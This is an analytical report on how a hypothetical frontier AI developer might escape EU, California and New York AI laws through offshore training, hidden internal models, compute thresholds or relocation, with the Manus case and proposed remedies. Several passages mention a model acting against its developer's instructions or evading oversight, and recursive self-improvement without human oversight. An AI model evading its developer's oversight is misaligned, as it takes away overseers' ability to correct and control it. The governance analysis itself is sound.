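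Two later drafts would go further than a moratorium by pairing pre-emption with federal duties. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports on a bipartisan proposal from June that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

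Neither draft appears to have become law, but states have continued to legislate. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the think tank AEI, counts Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law. According to CSIS, Illinois requires independent evaluations of frontier models, which California and New York leave optional.

If Congress replaces the state laws, how easily a developer can escape the new law will depend on what triggers it. A power to block the release of unsafe models in the United States would cover Halden's foreign-trained model.

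### The three moves compared

The table assumes that Halden keeps its head office in San Francisco and still sells to customers in the EU, California and New York.

| Move | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training abroad | Duties survive | Duties survive | Duties survive, because the model is deployed in New York |
| Weights abroad | Duties survive | Duties survive | Duties very probably survive |
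| Separate subsidiary trains the model | Duties survive; whoever markets the model under its own name is the provider | Duties probably survive; the group's revenue still counts | Duties survive, especially if the companies act in concert |

Halden remains subject to these laws after any of these moves as long as it keeps its customers. But the moves make enforcement harder, because an inspector from Brussels or Sacramento cannot walk into a data centre in another country, and the staff and records may be there too. Anyone can still check whether Halden has published a safety framework, but checking whether Halden follows it requires access to the company.

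Moving the whole company, including its head office and staff, would affect SB 53's reach more than the EU AI Act's, because the EU could still base its jurisdiction on the company's customers in the EU.

### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose Halden Research trains a model on servers abroad and never sells it. Only the group's researchers use it, to write code and design experiments for the next model.

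Internal use can still be dangerous, because someone could steal the weights or the model could act against its developer's instructions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems. This would happen inside a company, possibly long before it sold the resulting model.

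#### In the EU

The EU's duties on models mostly do not apply, since Halden has placed nothing on the market. The research exclusion also covers development in Paris, so Halden would not have to move abroad to avoid these duties. The preamble to the Act also exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

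Halden could lose this exemption if it used the hidden model to screen every request from its European customers, because the model would then be essential to a service it sells there. The preamble also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A regulator could cite that sentence against Halden, but a preamble guides the reading of a law's articles and cannot create a duty they lack, and Article 2 requires a model to be on the market, which Halden's is not.

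#### In California

SB 53 is the strongest of the three laws here because its duties on internal use apply to a large frontier developer whether or not it ever sells the model. The developer's safety framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

If Halden's managers in San Francisco started the run and their researchers use the model, Halden is probably the developer and owes these duties, even if the servers are abroad. If Halden Research has its own managers and researchers abroad, it alone may be the developer. Counting affiliates makes Halden Research large, but it doesn't give California jurisdiction over a foreign company or clearly make the subsidiary's model one of Halden's own.

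California would still have to find out that the model exists. Its best source of information may be reports from employees, since SB 53 protects those who are responsible for safety risks and report a serious danger to the state's attorney general. The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. Halden would therefore risk breaking the law if it told the public that it had no dangerous models while secretly running one abroad.

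#### In New York

New York also requires reports on internal use, but only for models with some connection to the state. If Halden's engineers in Manhattan work on the hidden model or log in to it from their office, Halden can expect the state to argue that the model is "operating" there in part. If nobody in New York works on or logs in to the model, the Act does not apply.

A developer that never releases a model gives up the revenue from selling it, so it has a strong reason to release the model eventually. A developer that delays release by several months loses much less. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that the results Anthropic published in December include unreleased models. The gap between internal and released models therefore matters even if every developer plans to sell its best models eventually.

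### Compute thresholds

All three laws use a compute threshold to identify the most capable models, so a model can fall outside a law without moving abroad. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The state threshold is ten times higher. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's threshold matches the one in Biden's revoked order.

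| Operations used in training | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 5 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk; extra safety duties | Not a frontier model |
| 3 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk; extra safety duties | Frontier model |

Legislators chose compute because it was a reasonable guide to a model's ability and they could measure it early. Caputo explains that more computing power and data had for years produced better models fairly predictably, and that only a few rich companies could afford the largest training runs. He warned in January 2025 that compute thresholds would miss more models if progress came from other sources, such as systems that spend longer reasoning about each answer.

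Evidence from Anthropic now supports his warning about thresholds. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. He says better training methods have contributed more to recent gains in ability than extra compute, although he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

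Those models would not be frontier models under either state law, whether they were trained in California or Norway. Both laws count reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, but this does not bring the models over the threshold. According to backslashN, an Anthropic employee has confirmed that the company's figure already includes that stage.

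Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic's largest models may still be above that threshold. Nesov reads the statement as consistent with this and guesses that Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, could have needed about 3 × 10^26 operations. He also guesses that newer methods make each operation about three times as effective. If both guesses are right, a developer could now build a model as capable as Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations, and that model could fall just outside both laws.

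A single model above the threshold makes its maker a frontier developer, but most duties apply only to that developer's frontier models. Halden would have to publish a risk assessment for its largest model but could release a smaller, nearly as capable model without one. SB 53's whistleblower protection is an exception because it covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models.

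Developers can also arrange training to stay under a threshold, which is one reason to let regulators designate models below it. CSIS notes that the European Commission can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, and it can also change the threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's regulator will publish recommended updates from 2028.

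backslashN worries that international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres will be less effective if developers can train dangerous models with less compute. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He guesses that a model stronger than Fable 5 would still take more than 10^26 operations, which is a large amount to hide.

Some proposals would regulate the whole company instead of each model, so that a developer's smaller models would also be covered. Others would measure what the model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

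Kaplan supports shared measures of this kind and published Anthropic's figures in reply. Loss reflects better methods as well as extra compute, and it doesn't depend on where a developer trains the model. But loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science and coding. A shared measure would also bind only the developers that adopted it.

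## Can an AI company move its headquarters out of reach?

Halden could also move its parent company, managers and staff to another country, rather than train abroad through a subsidiary. Rules triggered by sales would still apply, but its home government would lose much of its power over a company with no people or property there. Manus, the AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025, is the best recent test of whether a government will accept such a move.

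### How Manus left China

Xiao Hong founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022. Its engineers built the first versions of Manus, an agent that breaks a task into steps and assigns them to different language models. The company is therefore not a frontier developer, and its move was not meant to avoid safety rules. Chambers' legal commentary *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* dates the group's Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte, to about 2023, before Manus was released in March 2025.

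Manus's release was an instant success, and within weeks the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. The US Treasury then asked whether the deal broke American limits on investing in Chinese AI. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows*, American lawyers argued that it did not, because Manus's parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands and Manus stored its data outside China.

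By July 2025 Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Zhang (2026) reports that a Cayman holding company and a Singapore operating company had replaced its Beijing-centred structure. Of 120 employees, 40 core engineers moved to Singapore, and the company laid off the rest. Yan (2026), in *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control*, gives the same numbers but describes the 40 as the staff who remained in China. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

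On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never published a price, and press estimates range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would close its operations in China. According to Yan, neither company notified the Chinese authorities.

### The review and the order

Ten days later, China's commerce ministry announced that it would check the sale against its rules on export control, technology transfer, outbound investment and data. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state economic planner, summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao, who lived in Singapore, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says*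 (2026). Chambers notes that the Wall Street Journal described this as guidance rather than a formal ban, and that the commerce ministry said it was unaware of the restriction.

On 27 April the NDRC prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons. According to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), this was the first time China had ordered companies to unwind a completed deal under its security review rules.

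#### The legal hook

An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so it was not obvious that China could review the deal. The NDRC's office acted under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021. These cover foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China, including the purchase of a Chinese company's shares or assets. The parties must notify the government in advance if the buyer will gain actual control of a business in important information technology or other key technologies. If officials find that a completed investment affects national security, they can order the buyer to dispose of what it bought and restore the earlier position, and the companies cannot appeal.

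The order refers to the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project" without naming a company or giving reasons. Chambers infers that officials saw Manus as a single project that continued through the move, with almost the same product, technology and team. On that view, Meta's purchase of the Singapore company was an indirect investment in a Chinese business. Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* summarises state media commentaries that give the same interpretation. They describe a "look-through review", in which officials ignore the Singaporean company and ask where the technology, staff and data came from.

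The argument stretches the Measures, which cover investment within China, because most of what Meta bought had already left the country. The arbitrators in Tokios Tokelės refused to look beyond a company's place of incorporation because the treaty did not tell them to. The NDRC was under no such limit, and no court could overturn its decision.

According to O'Melveny, the NDRC probably preferred this tool because export controls and data rules do not let officials reverse a change of ownership. A merger review would have taken much longer, and the competition regulator would have had to publish a reasoned decision with evidence of harm to competition.

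#### Why Meta complied

A Chinese order has no direct force in California or Singapore. Meta maintained that the deal was lawful, but it did not challenge the order. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada suggests this was because Meta earns a large amount from Chinese advertisers, although it has no operations in China. The two founders were also in China and reportedly unable to leave.

Geopolitechs reported that the American government had not responded in the first days after the order, and suggested that Washington had disliked Meta's deal too. Yan, writing in mid-May, reports that the White House did protest and promised to defend American technology companies against "undue foreign interference".

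#### What has happened since

Undoing the deal took about four months. In June, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta had put a barrier between its data and Manus's and that the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. By July, the Chinese technology group Tencent was in talks to take the largest stake (Dina, 2026, *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*).

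Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back from Meta, Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported in August. Manus announced its independence on 11 August and said it would delete some users' data from the period since the sale (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). That month, Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* cited a Financial Times report that China planned to lift the founders' travel ban. Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore.

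Yan thought in May that Manus might close, but its parent raised more than $500 million in October, in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Its annualised revenue had reached about $500 million by June, five times the level when Meta bought it. It was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which would prepare it for a Hong Kong listing in 2027 at the earliest. Manus restructured to look less Chinese, but it may therefore end up with a Chinese legal base again.

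#### How far the case generalises

Some analysts think Manus and Meta simply handled the deal badly. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) reports that Manus had Beijing's approval to move, and ran into trouble when it agreed to sell itself to Meta less than six months later. Yan also considers the case an outlier, partly because Manus allegedly moved intellectual property to Singapore without proper approval. The two accounts conflict on whether the move was authorised. If Semafor is right, China accepted the new headquarters and objected only to the sale to a foreign buyer.

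China has since tightened its rules on leaving as well, with new outward investment regulations that took effect on 1 July 2026. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reads them as requiring approval for a very wide range of deals involving Chinese technology or staff, with fines of up to 10 per cent of a deal's value. Semafor cites a report that three Chinese AI companies, Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai, were considering dismantling their offshore holding structures after the Manus order. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, expects some founders to set up abroad from the start instead, which would leave much less for China to claim.

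The United States has also looked past a company's registered address. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but Congress treated it as a Chinese-controlled company and forced it to give up control of TikTok's American business. ByteDance now holds less than 20 per cent of the joint venture that runs it.

### Could an American developer leave?

In its 2026 post, Redwood Research argues that the US government could easily stop a frontier developer from leaving and probably would. Redwood is considering a company that wants to escape US power completely, for instance because federal rules are restrictive or the government punishes its critics. Such a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property abroad. Redwood thinks the employees could leave but the government could block the rest.

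#### Export controls on chips

The first premise is that export controls would keep the company's chips in the country and make them hard to replace. Chip manufacturers everywhere depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could threaten to cut off any manufacturer that supplied the company. It has already used export controls to restrict sales to Huawei.

One commenter asked how the post's argument fits with a president who allows Nvidia to sell chips to China. The author accepted this as weak evidence of a more permissive government, but argued that the cases differ because chip sales earn money for American companies, and Washington can stop them later but would struggle to bring back a developer that had left.

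Another commenter pointed out that today's chips matter less over two years or more, because developers keep buying new ones, and that much of Nvidia's manufacturing happens outside the United States. This weakens the point about stranded hardware but does not address the threat to manufacturers, which is the stronger half of the premise.

A third commenter observed that a developer could move its head office to Europe and keep renting data centres in the United States. This seems right, and no chips would have to cross a border. But the company would still be within reach of the US government, which could cut off the computing power it depends on.

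#### Emergency economic powers

The second premise relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once the president has declared an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the Act lets him freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Redwood argues that leaving would almost certainly involve a foreign transaction, such as buying property or paying a foreign cloud company, so the Act would apply even if no chips moved. The president does not need approval from Congress, and violators can go to prison.

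Using the Act against an American company is difficult because the Act requires a foreign threat. Redwood expects the government to say that the threat is frontier AI passing out of American control, and courts rarely question a president's judgment about an emergency. The Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's use of the Act for tariffs, but Redwood considers that ruling irrelevant because tariffs are taxes, whereas the Act was written to let presidents block transactions.

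Model weights are a harder case. One commenter doubted that any export restriction currently covers them. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that weights are information too. But the exemption does not protect some items under export control, so the government would probably put export controls on the weights first. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models shows that the Commerce Department can act quickly on a specific model.

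#### Cloud companies, banks and investors

Redwood's third premise is that a company willing to abandon its American assets would lose its competitive position. American cloud companies and every international bank that does business in the United States would have to stop serving it if the US government ordered them to. Without those banks, the company would struggle even to pay salaries. It would also lose its American investors.

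One commenter thought the last point was enough by itself, citing Crunchbase figures that put 2025 venture capital investment at $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe. Manus raised $500 million without American money, but Anthropic's cloud commitments are more than a thousand times larger. When asked where else a company might go, the post's author suggested that Saudi Arabia might be an option if it could provide the financing. Gulf states have roughly enough money, but their data centres still need chips whose export the US government controls.

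This premise doesn't depend on how a court would read any statute, and it would hold even if the government only hesitated or threatened. It is probably the strongest part of the argument.

#### Political will

The fourth premise is that the government would use these powers. Redwood compares a frontier developer's departure to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described American dominance in AI as a national security imperative, and the government has since bought a 10 per cent share in the chipmaker Intel. Members of both parties have supported keeping AI technology at home.

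This prediction is about a situation that has never happened, but the Manus case supports it. China let Manus, a much less important company, move and then intervened when the country was about to lose control of the company's technology. A president who had quarrelled with a developer would probably see its departure as another reason to punish it, though he might not mind losing it.

#### A gradual move, or a move to an ally

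A developer could avoid a dramatic announcement by opening foreign offices and data centres over several years, and no single step would necessarily force a president to decide. Redwood expects a backlash against this too, and cites a Biden administration rule that would have made companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States. But the government has rescinded that rule, which suggests that it is less worried about gradual moves than Redwood implies. American companies are already building in the Middle East with official support.

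A gradual move is therefore the most plausible way to leave, at least for computing power. The company would still depend on American banks, suppliers and investors, and a later president could stop the move at any stage.

Moving to an allied country would make a heavy-handed US response more awkward, but Redwood suggests that Washington could prosecute the company's leaders and deny it American cloud services without punishing the ally. It also lists times Washington has pressured friendly countries, such as when it used sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy.

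One commenter replied that this kind of pressure is pushing Europe to depend less on American technology, so the post's conclusion might hold for only two or three years. The same commenter doubted that the EU wants AI data centres. Others argued that frontier developers have nowhere to go, since any country rich enough to host one already depends on the United States, China or the EU. One of them thought Canada was independent enough, but another thought its trade with the United States gave Washington too much power over it.

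The post's author suggested that a company close to human-level AI might shift that balance in its new host's favour. A commenter replied that this is unlikely, because if the company already has human-level AI, its current government will take control before it can leave, and if it does not have it yet, it has nothing special to offer the new host.

Redwood's case against a sudden and complete exit is convincing. It applies much less to the foreign subsidiaries and rented servers discussed in the previous section, since a company can train one model abroad without leaving. It also depends on the president wanting to stop the move. A developer might try to avoid a state law by moving from California to Texas, which doesn't require a president's approval.

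### Offers from abroad

Some companies and governments see a reason to move the other way. Euronews reported in September 2026 that a German start-up was moving its parent company out of the United States. European founders often set up an American parent company because American investors prefer one. Reversing that structure is mostly an exchange of shares, and none of Redwood's four premises would normally prevent it, because the staff and technology are already in Europe.

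American tax law would make the same step less useful to Halden. If an American company's shareholders swap their shares for at least 80 per cent of a new foreign parent, the United States generally taxes the parent as an American company. The main exception is for groups with substantial business in the parent's home country. A start-up with most of its people in Germany might qualify, but Halden would not, because most of its people are in San Francisco.

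Austria began trying to attract whole laboratories after Anthropic's dispute with the US government over the military use of its models. An Austrian parent company could use Austria's investment treaties with countries outside the EU, which might interest a developer with data centres around the world. But Austria's invitation does not cover chips, cloud contracts or financing, and EU regulators could easily act against a laboratory with its head office in Vienna.

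Such offers may still be useful to a company that does not intend to accept them, because it can mention them in negotiations at home.

### Relocation as a threat

A threat to leave can change a rule even if the company stays. Halden would rationally leave a market only if compliance cost more than the profit it would give up. If it earns $1 billion a year in Europe and the rules cost it $50 million, its threat is a bluff. But the bluff can still work, because regulators can't see Halden's accounts and may care about jobs and prestige as well as the rules.

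#### A model of governments and firms

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage & Regulatory Capture*, treat threats to relocate as part of a wider contest. Their model is conceptual and has no equations.

Governments compete for a lead in AI. They use AI regulation, privacy law and intellectual property law to promote their national interests, so a government may loosen a rule to attract companies or tighten one to protect its own industry. In response, companies can choose where to operate and try to shape the rules, sometimes to the point of regulatory capture, where the regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control.

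If countries' rules differ and companies can move between them, companies will practise regulatory arbitrage. Each country can protect itself by applying its own rules to everyone who does business there, but companies then have to satisfy many inconsistent regimes. This fragmentation is expensive for companies and can leave a country's users without the best products.

The three scholars expect this to push countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules. They also expect agreement to be difficult, because high stakes and differing national interests push countries towards isolationism. They draw on earlier contests over competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing.

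Applied to Halden, the possible outcomes give a threat to relocate very different values:

| Outcome | Rules | Value of Halden's threat to move its headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage | Countries differ, and some offer lighter rules to attract developers | High, if it can take its business with it |
| Fragmentation | Each country applies its own rules to anyone who sells there | Low, because a new address changes few duties |
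| Clubs | Similar countries share common rules | Low within the club; higher if an attractive country stays outside |
| Isolationism | Each country holds on to its own technology and distrusts foreign suppliers | Close to zero, because its home government will block the exit |

The Manus order fits the last row, and Redwood's argument depends on the United States behaving the same way. The EU AI Act fits the second row. The model does not predict which outcome will prevail, and different rules can fall in different rows at the same time.

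#### OpenAI and the EU

In May 2023, while the European Parliament was working on its version of the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, accused the company of blackmail. Two days after his London remarks, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

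Parliament still voted for duties on foundation models three weeks after the threat, and the final Act kept duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI announced a Dublin office that September and signed the EU's code of practice for these models in 2025.

OpenAI had more success with ordinary lobbying. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had privately argued in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk in themselves. The final Act largely reflects that position. Other companies and several governments wanted similar changes, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's lobbying mattered, but the public threat seems to have annoyed Breton and had little other effect.

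A threat to withhold a product is more believable than a threat to move a company, and developers have withheld products before. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the data protection regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It restored access after adding privacy notices and an age check, so the company changed more than the regulator did. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model that could interpret images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and gave up some European users without relocating any of its business.

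#### California

Threats to leave a state should be more credible than threats to leave a country, because export controls cannot stop a company from moving to Texas. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models, warning in a letter that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters.

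Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. He had heard the same warning from much of the industry and several members of Congress, so the veto does not show that OpenAI's letter worked. A year later he signed the lighter SB 53, and the industry stayed in California.

OpenAI came closer to using the location of its headquarters as leverage in 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the plan, but OpenAI denied that it intended to leave. In October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments on safety and the charity's assets and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state.

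## What can governments do to stop evasion through structure?

California got OpenAI to promise to stay because the company needed the state's consent at the time, and few regulators will have that leverage. A government can also write its rules so that moving a subsidiary, a training run or a file of weights has very little effect on whether they apply. It can regulate the whole corporate group, put duties on whoever runs the hardware, or agree on minimum standards with other governments. To protect itself against claims for compensation, it has to change its investment treaties.

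### Regulating the company instead of the model

Many safety duties in the EU and state laws depend on how much compute a developer used to train a particular model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the rules should instead depend on a characteristic of the company. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

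They share Caputo's concern that training compute is becoming a poor guide to a model's ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and legislators have to decide whether those operations count. If a model above the threshold designs a more efficient successor below it, they also have to decide whether the successor should be treated the same way. States could answer these questions differently, and a developer would prefer the answer that kept its model below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises some earlier accounting advice because letting developers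 leave out repeated computations and abandoned versions of a model allows them to hide much of their work from regulators.

A company-wide trigger, such as annual research spending, makes most of these questions unimportant. If Halden spends $3 billion a year on research, it stays a covered developer whether it keeps its next model just below 10^26 operations, delays the release or never releases the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that such a company could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in any model it is training, storing or deploying. That duty would cover the hidden internal models that the EU's rules mostly miss. A spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which counts as small under California's SB 53.

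Company-wide rules can cover dangers that do not come from a single model, such as the theft of an algorithmic secret or sabotage by an employee. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products change quickly and depend on how well the whole firm manages risk. By contrast, drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a pill does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

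#### Splitting the company

The obvious way to avoid a spending threshold is to divide the spending among several companies. Halden could spend $700 million in each of three companies, in Delaware, Ireland and Singapore, and argue that none had reached $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with this: judges can pierce the corporate veil, labour law allows several companies to be treated as one employer, and banking law takes common control into account. They add that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so a sham would be easy to spot.

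The second reply is stronger than the first. The sample text refers to "an individual or entity" and does not mention affiliates, so a legislature that copied it would have to rely on judges to pierce the corporate veil, which they do only in unusual cases. The simple remedy is to add up spending across all companies under common control, as SB 53 does with revenue. The statute should also count what a company pays others to develop models for it. Otherwise Halden could evade the rule by hiring a laboratory that it does not control.

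Counting a foreign subsidiary's spending does not give a regulator power over the subsidiary, so the statute could also make the parent responsible for its subsidiaries' compliance. This works as long as the parent stays within the regulator's jurisdiction.

#### Missing the smaller developers

A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes building competitive models at substantially lower cost as a key advantage of Chinese developers. A high spending threshold could miss some of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that "we do not have any very good answer" to the risks from systems behind the frontier. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure and argue that the largest developers will still need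 special rules.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would keep the rules aimed at models and update the definition as abilities and efficiency improve. It notes that the EU AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. This approach keeps the rules focused on a few models, but it requires a regulator that can keep up. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a regulator can, and they warn that a trigger based on dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.

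A law could combine the two approaches by applying company-wide duties to any group that has either trained a model above a compute threshold or spent more than a set amount. To avoid these duties, Halden would have to stay below both limits, which is hard for a company that wants to remain at the frontier. The drawback is that more companies would have to comply, including some whose models pose little danger.

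### Duties on cloud and data-centre operators

A company-wide rule still depends on what the company reports. If Halden trains a model on rented machines, the owner of the machines also has records of the work. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose making these operators intermediaries between regulators and developers, much as governments already require banks to check their customers and report suspicious payments. They give operators four roles:

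| Role | What the operator does | Effect on a secret training run |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protects weights and data from theft | Little, although it reduces the danger if the run succeeds |
| Record-keeping | Records who the customer is and how much compute it uses | An investigator can find the run afterwards |
| Verification | Checks the customer's identity and reported compute | The customer can't easily report a smaller run |
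| Enforcement | Refuses or cuts off service | The run stops |

Operators already collect much of the necessary information for billing. Heim and colleagues think billing records and basic data on hardware use would probably let an operator tell training from ordinary use of a model and estimate the compute involved. The operator could not check what data the customer used, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code. Further research might allow customers to prove such facts without revealing anything else.

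These duties can apply across borders because they fall on the company that owns the data centre, wherever it is. If Halden rents machines in Norway from Microsoft, the United States can demand the records from Microsoft, but it needs Norway's help if Halden rents from a Norwegian operator. Some developers, such as Google and Meta, own their data centres and would be reporting on themselves. Heim and colleagues want the duties to apply to these developers too, so that a company can't escape them by calling its computing internal.

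A developer could also divide a training run among several operators or disguise it as other work. Heim and colleagues list such evasion as an unsolved technical problem. Dividing the run would help the developer less if every operator reported to the same authority.

The main objections are that customers do not want a supplier examining confidential work, and that foreign governments may avoid American cloud companies that report to Washington. Heim and colleagues reply that only customers with very large workloads would need scrutiny. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations weakens that reply. To detect such runs, regulators would have to lower the reporting threshold, which would reduce privacy for more customers.

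The duties could also lead to treaty claims, because a data centre is the kind of asset that investment treaties protect most clearly. A record-keeping duty costs a data centre's owner little, but an order to cut off the site's largest customer could eliminate most of its income, so a government should be ready to show why it gave the order.

### The US rule on offshore chips

Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 goes further for Chinese companies, restricting the supply of advanced chips to data centres that sell them substantial computing power.

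#### How Chinese companies used structure

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. A Chinese developer could get around the controls by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary or by renting them in another country. Both methods resemble Halden's plans.

Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese AI companies had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The opening appeared after the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs US export controls, stated that exporters still needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that this requirement dates from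 November 2023 and applies even if the buyer is in another country.

Renting chips was simpler because it was legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that export controls did not cover the sale of computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not import into China.

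#### What the rule requires

The new rule regulates the supply of chips rather than the customer. Under its main test, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

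"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the threshold is about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Machines running continuously at that speed would take over four years to reach California's 10^26 operations and about five months to reach the EU's 10^25. This speed threshold is less than a hundredth of the one for data centres in Biden's order.

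Some features of the rule are aimed at avoidance:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't divide its Chinese business among several linked sites.
- The rule covers later changes of use. An operator that bought chips for other customers needs a licence before it can use them to provide Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold.
- A foreign manufacturer can't avoid the rule by building American chips into its own product.

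Data centres that already sold this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports.

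#### What Moonshot expects to lose

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI usually leaves six months between major releases. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the company expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Its competitor Z.AI had hoped to finish its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but one source said the rule could delay the launch until early 2027 or later.

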